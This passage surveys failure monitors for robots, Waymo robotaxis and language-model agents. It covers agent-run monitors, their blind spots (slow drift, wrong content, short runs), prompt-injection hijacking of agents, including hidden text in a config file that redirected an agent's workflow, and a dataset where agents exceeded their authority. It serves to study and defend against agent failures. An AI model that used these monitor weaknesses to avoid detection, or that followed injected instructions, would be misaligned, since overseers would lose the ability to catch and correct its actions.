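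Entropy distinguishes a robot with two good options from one with no clear plan. Suppose half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with the two groups ten cells apart. The entropy is 1 bit. If the plans instead scatter evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the entropy is 3 bits. Variance ranks the cases in the opposite order, with 25 squared cell widths for the first and 5.25 for the second, even though the first robot can safely take either route.

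FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, because one odd frame seldom ruins a task. It warns of a failure when both totals exceed their thresholds. Requiring both cannot raise more false alarms than using either score alone, so a conformal bound on one score's false-alarm rate also holds for the combined rule.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, which were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. On average, FIPER predicted 92% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. The best earlier method reached 69%. FIPER's correct warnings came after an average of 30% of the maximum running time, early enough in many cases for someone to intervene.

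An alarm on 35% of successful runs would be a burden in a factory where few runs fail. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, FIPER would flag 46 of them along with about 330 successful ones, so 12% of its alarms would be correct. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type based on results from the test tasks. They did the same for the rival methods, but all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

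The threshold behind these results carries no guarantee, because it treats each moment of a run separately. With a conformal threshold for whole runs, FIPER predicted 72% of failures, and its warnings came after 47% of the maximum time. It also raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs, above the 1% to 10% that the researchers had aimed for. They attribute this mainly to the test runs, many of which involved objects or positions unlike those in calibration, so the runs were not exchangeable. The calibration sets were also small. With ten runs, the conformal formula gives a finite threshold only for a false-alarm rate of at least 1/11, or 9.1%.

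Requiring both signs also means that FIPER can miss failures. If a controller consistently plans to reach for the wrong place in an unfamiliar scene, the entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm. Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm for either sign alone. With the same type of threshold, this method predicted every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

### A second opinion for robot arms

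Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, returned to AESOP's order of a fast detector followed by a slower model. For each moment of a task, their monitor, FIDeL, stores the average appearance of each part of the image and how much it varied between demonstrations. It matches a new frame to the most similar moment and flags the frame if too many parts of the image differ from what was usual then. A model that can interpret images then receives the current frame, a matching frame from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious areas, and determines whether the difference threatens the task.

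On a real soldering task, the first stage flagged many harmless changes, such as screws lying on the work surface. With the second stage, FIDeL flagged 86% of frames that showed a failure and passed 75% of the others. Rolland and colleagues found that the detector still depended on varied demonstrations, as AESOP's did. It also has trouble detecting steps done in the wrong order. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, each frame can closely match some moment of a correct demonstration, so the monitor may never flag the mistake.

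## Robotaxis that asked people for confirmation during a blackout

AESOP's drone consulted a language model about unfamiliar scenes. Waymo's robotaxis send some of their questions to people. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led to so many questions at once that the answers came late, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.

Waymo has not published what triggers a request. Waymo (2024) wrote that a car can ask for information when it "encounters a particular situation on the road". In a letter later published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo said a car asks in an ambiguous situation where more context may help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The trigger could be a novelty score, low confidence in a prediction or a fixed rule about dark traffic signals. The blackout therefore shows what can happen after an agent doubts a situation, but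 it can't show how well a novelty score performed.

It is also not known how often the cars ask. Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

### The afternoon of the blackout

A fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators, that cars wait at the intersection until someone answers.

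The timeline below combines Waymo's account with the city's, from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number |
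| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a street near a burning building |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of cars to its depots |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about stopped cars reach their peak |

Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog created by a spike in requests. That may not explain the car at the substation, which was blocking traffic more than two and a half hours before the spike.

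Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for confirmation.

The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four.

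### How many people does it take to answer?

A support team that normally copes can fall behind. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes 30,000 seconds of work per hour, and one person can supply 3,600, so about 8 people are busy on average.

If the cars ask independently, the number of people needed at any moment usually stays within about three of that average. A team of 17, twice the average, would be large enough more than 99% of the time.

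If a blackout made every car send questions ten times as often, answering all 10,000 questions an hour would take 83 people. A team of 17 could answer only 2,040. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no new questions. Each car would get an answer only about every 29 minutes and would stand still for about 23 of them. At any moment, around 800 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped. After the power returned and the cars went back to one question an hour, the team would still need about half an hour to clear the queue.

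The error is assuming that the cars' requests for confirmation are independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to flag the same scenes as unfamiliar, so one event can trigger requests from all of them. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary days doesn't capture this, because it is an average over cars that rarely send requests for the same reason.

Software that asks for help less often on ordinary days can leave the team less prepared for a blackout. If each car asked only once every two hours on ordinary days, about 4 people would be busy on average and a team of 10 would usually be enough. But a blackout would still require 83 people unless the software also asked fewer questions during it. In its letter, Waymo said it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, and will adjust staff numbers as its cars ask for help less often per mile. Such a plan needs a separate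 reserve for events that affect many cars at once.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could give each car fewer than three answers an hour. Assistants also need certification for each kind of request, so some may not have been able to help with dark signals. Waymo says answers normally arrive within seconds, but it has not said how many people were answering on the day of the blackout or how long each answer took.

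City dispatchers also had to queue for the emergency hotline. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo said the surge in requests also caused the hotline delays. If so, the hotline was of limited use as a backup because the same event overloaded both it and the main system.

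### When waiting is the fallback

Stopping is often a sensible fallback when a single car can't determine how to proceed. It delays the passenger by a few seconds and avoids a possible collision. But a stopped car also blocks the road, and the obstruction is worse when many cars stop together.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls were an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* adds his explanation that too many cars needed help at once. Waymo's later account of the backlog fits this view, although Waymo had also designed the cars to wait for an answer.

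In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggested that poor methods of ranking, queueing and assigning such requests could cause compounding delays, longer than those from a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free certain cars first. A system that treats every car as independent would struggle to find the right order. For example, if car A is waiting behind car B, answering A's request doesn't help until B moves.

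Smith was speculating, before Waymo had explained the backlog. Another early theory was that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections, which several experts suspected, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo says instead that the answers were slow.

Smith also questioned whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help should count as fully responsible for its own fallback. Under the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person, while a level 3 car can rely on one to take over. Smith argued that a car that pauses where a human driver would not is arguably at level 3. Waymo stresses in its letter that its cars stay in control throughout and resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Dark signals during the blackout were an exception, because the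 cars waited for confirmation.

A time limit would make the cars less dependent on prompt answers. If no answer came within a minute, for example, a car could treat the intersection as a four-way stop or pull over where it was not in the way. It could proceed cautiously if it had asked only to confirm its own assessment, but it should not proceed if it could not detect whether the way was clear.

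Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" for its fleet. The city objected that power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen. The cars had encountered dark traffic signals before, and Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The number of signals dark at once was new, but a car cannot observe that number from a single intersection.

### One answer for the whole area

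Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out. This gives cars there the missing context for the dark signals, so they send fewer confirmation requests about them. In the example with 1,000 cars, if the mark brought each car back to one request an hour, the number of people needed would fall from 83 to 8.

Waymo has also added an alert that detects sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This fleet-wide novelty detector scores the rate of requests instead of the content of a scene. But on 20 December, the spike began only 55 minutes before Waymo suspended its service, so an alert then would have saved less time than marking the region at noon, when some signals were already dark.

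During the blackout, police directed traffic at some intersections, and a car that had only a regional mark for the power cut could still misread an officer's signals. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

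Human answers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A quick confirmation also doesn't help much if the assistant approves whatever the car proposes.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described further changes, including a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. The city has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans, test them with local agencies and update them as their fleets grow. The city also wants data on the length and location of stops, which would show whether the remedy works.

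Cars still blocked one another after these changes. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis that waited behind a disabled one on 4 July instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, so this was not a repeat of the December backlog. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, the mayor's office now thinks robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones. The city uses virtual boundaries to keep the cars away from large events.

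### Cars that kept going when they should have stopped

Waymo's cars made the opposite error on freeways in 2026. On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Six similar events had occurred in Phoenix in April. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

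These causes call for different remedies. If a car does not recognise a closure, it may not register any uncertainty, so setting it to request help more readily may make no difference. If it recognises the closure but gives it too little weight, that weight needs to increase. Waymo's June update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered one.

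The incursions continued on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police do this by weaving slowly across all lanes, usually to make a gap in which others can clear debris or an accident.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering active construction zones. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

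Asking a person is also less useful at freeway speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, or 67 miles an hour, covers 300 metres while it waits 10 seconds for an answer, so it has to slow down or leave the lane before anyone replies. Waymo says it does not intend remote assistance for split-second collision avoidance.

Making every car more willing to stop could reduce freeway incursions but create more blocked intersections in the next blackout. Dark signals and closed lanes need separate rules, because a car can often proceed through a dark signal by taking turns but must stay out of a closed lane.

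CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state will keep its freeway ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. The resulting recall covers 4,488 cars. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

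## Monitors that compare a language-model agent's run with its healthy runs

A language-model agent writes messages and calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. Its run is the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results between receiving a task and giving a final answer. During a run, an agent may repeat the same search many times or use a garbled tool result as if it were valid.

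A second language model could check every step for problems, but that can cost more than running the agent. A cheaper method is to record healthy runs, in which nothing went wrong, and score each new step by how far it departs from them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind that takes less than a millisecond per step.

### Predicting the next step

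The monitor reduces each step to 43 measurements. Thirty-two represent the step's text, including any tool result. A fixed formula assigns each three-character fragment of the text to one of 32 slots, so texts with similar spelling get similar numbers, but the numbers reveal little about meaning. Four more measurements summarise the surprisal of the words the model wrote. The remaining seven record the type of action, how long it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

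For each group, several small neural networks predict the next step's measurements from the steps so far. Their internal connections are random and never change. Training adjusts only the final layer and takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional network of the same general type.

The monitor then divides each prediction error by the usual size of that error in healthy runs. If a measurement is 3.5, the prediction was 2.0 and the usual error is 0.5, the scaled error is 3. The monitor squares the scaled errors, takes the largest in each group and averages that maximum over the networks. Like the prediction error of a world model, this score measures surprise. A familiar tool call can score highly if it comes at a point where healthy runs do something else.

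### Adding up small deviations

A failing agent may produce a long series of steps that are each only slightly unusual. The monitor therefore keeps a running sum S, which statisticians call CUSUM and which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each step, the monitor updates the sum by the rule

S = max(0, S + z − k).

Here z is the step's score relative to healthy runs, where 0 is typical and 1 is one standard deviation higher. The constant k allows for ordinary variation.

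Suppose k is 0.5, the threshold is 3 and every step from some point on has a z of 1. Each of these steps adds 0.5 to the sum, which reaches 3.0 after six steps. The seventh raises it to 3.5 and triggers an alarm, although no single step would have crossed the threshold alone. An isolated step with a z of 2 would raise the sum from zero to 1.5, and three typical steps with a z of 0 would bring it back to zero.

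The sum cannot fall below zero. Without that limit, 100 typical steps would lower it to −50, and a failing agent could then run at a z of 1 for more than 100 steps before the monitor flagged it.

The underwater camera system compared each score with the average of the last ten seconds, so a slow change could raise the average along with the score. The running sum avoids this by comparing scores with a fixed set of healthy runs. It still misses some slow changes, because a steady z of 0.4 never accumulates if k is 0.5, and an agent that drifts gradually may remain easy to predict from one step to the next. Dubey found that every monitor based on single-step surprise missed slow drift away from the goal.

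The monitor keeps a separate sum for each group of measurements and raises an alarm if any sum exceeds the threshold. This prevents one large error from being averaged away among many small ones, as happened when the toy car with socks on its wheels skidded. In simulations, keeping separate sums mattered more than the choice of network, and a conventional network with the same sums did better than Dubey's network.

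To set the threshold, Dubey found the highest sum in each healthy run kept out of training and usually chose a value that 5% of these sums exceeded. The intended false-alarm rate is therefore per run, however many steps the run contains.

### Which failures the monitor caught

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, and 770 of those runs used real tools. Most of the agents used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Dubey also included one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most tests, Dubey introduced a failure partway through the run, so the step where it began was known.

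The table shows the share of introduced failures that the monitor caught. Some types of failure did not occur in all nine datasets that Dubey compared.

| Failure | Share caught, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine |
| Agent abruptly leaves its goal | 66–86% in four of five |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
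| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor did well when a failure changed the agent's actions. But a wrong document may change only the content of the answer. The agent still makes the usual calls in the usual order, and the 32 text measurements barely differ between relevant and irrelevant documents.

Dubey then added nine measurements of content, including whether a tool result resembles the query and whether its data are well formed. In the best version, these raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% and of the other failures from 74% to 79%. The monitor still can't detect a wrong number in the correct format this way. If a shop's database returns a price of $45 instead of $54, the monitor needs another source to catch the mistake.

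A language model that judges the steps may miss different failures. On one dataset, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught every case in which the agent left its goal but only 18% of the cases with one kind of corrupted tool result, all of which Dubey's monitor happened to catch. Across all types of failure, the judge caught 55%, so paying for a judge at every step would still have left many failures undetected.

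### How much time is left to notice

The monitor's running sum needs several steps to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler detector that needs much less computation and scores each step separately by how far its measurements are from the healthy average. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the failure's onset, 14 points higher when four to eight steps remained, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained. On two datasets of short runs, the simpler detector was better at ranking failed runs above healthy ones.

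In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs assembled by other researchers, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset, which left the monitor little time to detect it. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. It caught 51% of the failures that began at least nine steps before the run ended, but these made up only 7% of the failed runs.

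Another outside collection, ATBench, contains runs labeled safe or unsafe. The monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught about half of the unsafe runs in which the agent exceeded its authority, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

Failures that arise naturally may also differ from those a researcher introduces. Dubey ran an agent on 30 tasks without interference, and 11 runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped without answering, and in three it made up a count. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts and on the whole scored the failed runs lower than the healthy ones. A simple program that checked the last step for an answer caught all seven runs that lacked one.

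### A new model needs new healthy runs

Healthy runs look different from one model to another. Dubey trained the monitor on runs by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and then used it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks, tools and introduced failures were the same, but the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of Llama's healthy runs.

Dubey used the area under the curve to measure how well the monitor separated failed runs from healthy ones. This is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a healthy one. The transferred monitor reached 0.527, hardly better than guessing. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy runs by Llama, it reached 0.885.

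Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms on Llama, but it could not have improved the ranking. That required recalibrating the monitor to Llama's ordinary steps. Recalibration here means refitting the whole monitor, which takes seconds once the healthy runs are available. Dubey's method needs at least 15 healthy runs.

According to Dubey, the healthy runs used for calibration must match the agent's tools, typical response times and temperature, as well as its model. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a high temperature, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even though its reference runs used the same temperature, so matching the settings may not be enough. A company that regularly updates its agent's model or tools would have to collect new reference runs each time, and could not rely on the alarms until it had enough.

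Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, tried an easier way to adapt a monitor to a new model. Their system, OAT, trains on about 80 successful runs by the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 and scores steps by the model's internal activations. To score runs by GPT-4o, they had Qwen read the transcripts and adjusted the resulting activations so that their overall statistics matched those from training. The adjustment required runs by GPT-4o but no labels showing which had succeeded. The area under the curve on the GPT-4o runs was 0.758.

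However, OAT looks for the steps that caused a failure in runs already known to have failed, so it doesn't have to distinguish failed runs from healthy ones, the task on which Dubey's transferred monitor failed. It also scored only 0.629 on failed runs by the same model whose runs it was trained on. In 78% of those failed runs, its three highest-scoring steps included a real error, and a standard method that scored each step separately did equally well.

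### Fixed checks on the same runs

Some failures can be found without a record of healthy runs. In one set of 120 runs, the agent had to look up figures and report a total. Dubey wrote one check that recalculated the total from the tool results the agent received, and another that tested whether the agent had made every call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
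| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Both checks | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, so the comparison favours them. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, while the total alone caught 54%. They again raised no false alarms in the 64 healthy runs, but that sample is small, and a check with a true false-alarm rate of 4.6% would have a 5% chance of raising none. The checks also worked without adjustment on runs by the Llama model, whereas the monitor had to be refitted.

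Another check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of one type of corrupted result, almost always within one step. This is a simple form of novelty detection that uses the tool's specification instead of the operating history.

All these checks require someone to state in advance what a correct run must contain, which is easy for a sum of prices and much harder for a research summary. Their accuracy also depends on the details of their rules. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a monitor that withheld an answer after two tool errors or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. The number rule was wrong about three quarters of the time, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

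With GPT-4o-mini, Gurram's monitor appeared to reduce wrong answers from 56% of tasks to 33%. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37%. Gurram then rescored the runs with a stricter method that compared each answer with the correct tool results. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without it, the agent had got 100 of these wrong, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong ones. Any monitor that can stop an agent should be compared with random stopping, because stopping more often always prevents some errors.

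### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey used the two checks to trigger repairs in the set of 120 runs, of which 63 had succeeded and 57 had failed. The checks flagged 55 of the failed runs. Dubey rolled each flagged run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and discarded everything after it. The agent then continued from that step with new calls to the model.

Some runs would succeed on a second attempt by luck, so Dubey compared several kinds of hint with a retry without a hint. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

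| What the agent received after the rollback | Failed runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The check's full finding, including figures | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |

Telling the agent which check had failed recovered about 25 of the 55 runs. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so the repairs spoiled none, and successes rose from 63 (52%) to 88 (73%). The repairs added about one model call per run, averaged over all 120 runs.

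Agents given the full finding recovered no more often than those told only to check their work, even though the finding contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs. Naming the failed check was the only hint that was clearly better than a plain retry after correcting for the number of hints tested.

These repairs relied on the fixed checks. If the monitor had triggered them instead, its 17% false-alarm rate means about 11 successful runs would also have been rolled back, and each would have risked losing a correct answer. Dubey separately tried repairs after the monitor's alarms in 25 runs with five types of introduced failure. A retry worked in four of the five runs where the agent had strayed from its goal. It could not help when a tool was broken, because the agent received the same bad result again. An agent caught in a loop benefited because its run ended after 10 steps instead of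 30.

### Learning the usual order of tool calls

A monitor can learn which tools an agent normally calls, and in what order, instead of predicting measurements. Forrest's monitor did this for the system calls of ordinary programs. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents and also checks whether the content of each call fits. It needs only the log of tool calls and results, so it can work even if the agent's instructions and reasoning are confidential.

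One of their examples is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, gets a list of recommended departments and then fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might need orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch the two checklists in either order.

TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels. A tool's level starts as the earliest position at which it appears in any past run, and the system then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs. The agent can call tools at the same level, such as the department checklists, in any order. The system splits each run into short units that contain one tool from each level. The example above splits into one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. With 18 departments, 18 units cover every combination of visits, whereas a list of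 whole sequences would need 306 entries just for visits to two departments.

A language model then reads the past examples of each unit and summarises the conditions under which that unit occurs. If earlier patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, both symptoms become part of the rule for that unit. For a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions match, so the model can accept "chest discomfort" where the rule lists "chest pain". Checking the conditions can detect a familiar sequence used for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

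Liu and colleagues tested the system on the hospital agent and on an agent that handles a company's purchase requests. They recorded 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. In half of the abnormal runs, the agent made its calls in a new order, for example because it searched for sensitive files. The other half had a familiar order of calls but the wrong content.

With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal hospital runs and 93% of the abnormal purchase runs. On its own, the same model caught 78% and 76%. The published scores imply false-alarm rates of about 3% for the hospital agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. Half of the test runs were abnormal. If only 1 run in 1,000 were abnormal, fewer than 3% of the flags on the hospital agent would be correct.

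The type of abnormal run that was easier to detect depended on the agent. For the hospital agent, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught 141 of the 150 new sequences and 148 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content. For the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 new sequences with each of the five language models tested, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the model. When runs were not split into units, TraceAegis mixed the rules for different departments, and the share of its hospital-agent flags that were correct fell from 97% to 65% with DeepSeek-V3.

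Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's security testers tampered with the agent's workflow, for instance by hiding text in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered runs. Liu and colleagues did not report how many normal runs it flagged.

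All three agents followed nearly fixed workflows, which suits this method. An agent that writes software or does open-ended research may rarely repeat a sequence of calls, so many of its ordinary runs would contain new units. TraceAegis also never removes sequences from its record of allowed ones, so if an abnormal run enters the record by mistake, it will treat the same sequence as familiar from then on, as PHAD did with attacks in its training data.

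### Larger models and longer runs

Most of Dubey's evidence comes from models much weaker than those in current agents. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash give some idea of how much the model matters, because its tasks and tools matched those of one Qwen dataset. The monitor caught 38% of failures with Gemini and 57% with Qwen, but Gemini's runs ended sooner after the failure began. Among runs with a similar number of steps left after that point, it caught 53% and 56%. The number of remaining steps may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

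If so, the monitor could do better on agents that work for hundreds of steps. But a long run also has more chances for a false alarm, and a capable agent may find many good ways to complete a task, which would make healthy runs vary more and require a higher threshold. Dubey's data cannot show which effect is larger.

Tests with a wider range of models are less encouraging. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 runs by 39 models on tasks such as browsing websites and working in a command line. It included three older detectors that train only on successful runs, each with its threshold set for 10% false alarms. One caught 8% to 15% of failed runs and another 18% to 56%, depending on the type of task. The third caught every failure in three of the four groups of tasks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm, which is about one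 or two steps in a 30-step run.

Huang and colleagues' own monitor trains on failed runs as well as successful ones. It caught 56% to 93% of failures, with an average of 15% to 39% of the run remaining. Its advantage over the older detectors may come partly from better inputs, since those detectors used only short codes for each action. None of the three worked like Dubey's monitor, so the study doesn't show how well a running sum would have done on the same runs.

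Successful runs are not always good examples for a monitor to learn from. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs by customer-service agents against five rules for handling orders and refunds, and found that 21 runs broke at least one rule. A monitor trained on those runs would learn the violations as normal behaviour.

Most of the failures in Dubey's and Liu's tests were also induced deliberately. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), another detector that learns from normal behaviour, reports high accuracy on synthetic tests. The 11 natural failures in Dubey's 30 undisturbed runs are too few to establish a detection rate, and all came from small models. A stronger model may loop less often and make more plausible mistakes, which Dubey's monitor detects poorly.

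## Unseen tools, rare attacks and unclear baselines in agent security

An attacker can also make a language-model agent go wrong by putting hostile text that looks like an instruction in an email, web page or document that the agent reads. If the agent follows it, for example by sending money or data to the attacker, security researchers call the agent hijacked. A hijacked agent may not repeat itself or run into tool errors, the signs that monitors trained on healthy runs caught most often. But it has to act through its tools, so the hijacking may still be detectable in its record of tool calls.

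Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested whether detectors could recognise hijacked runs from such records. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard. In the test sets that also contained normal runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second source. A company's own sessions probably contain far fewer attacks, and its agents' tools change over time.

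### The detectors

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in which agents handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. Each detector reads something different:

- The behaviour detector uses ten measurements, such as the length of the run and of the tool results.
- The tool-count detector adds the number of times the agent called each known tool.
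- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten measurements.
- The embedding detector converts the text of each step, including the tool's name and its result, into an embedding.
- The word detector gives a weight to each word and pair of words in the full text of the run.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released. It gives a language model the user's request and a list of the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the newest action serves some other goal. The monitor needs no training on past runs.

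The five trained detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so they don't score novelty alone. But they have the same difficulties with rare events and unseen values.

### When 2% of sessions contain an attack

About half of the runs in the main AgentDrift test contain an attack. Abbasi and colleagues calculated how many alerts would be correct if only 2% did. They set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. AlignmentCheck instead flagged a run if it flagged any step in it. The table leaves out the embedding detector, which did almost as well as the word detector in this test.

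| Detector | Area under the curve | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Correct alerts at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| Tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Words | 0.999 | 76% | 0 of 825 | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% |

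In the original test set, about 80% of the tool-count detector's alerts are correct. At a 2% attack rate, this would fall to 7.6%. Out of 1,000 sessions, the detector would flag 15 of the 20 hijacked ones and 188 harmless ones. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each alert, checking them all would take about 51 hours.

The result also depends on the kind of harmless runs the detector is used on. AgentDrift includes some that are hard to tell from attacks. The tool-count detector flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless runs. At the same 2% attack rate, between 3.9% and 11.7% of its alerts would therefore be correct, depending on the mix of the two kinds. A company can't tell where it falls in that range without measuring false alarms on its own sessions.

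### How a detector represents a new tool

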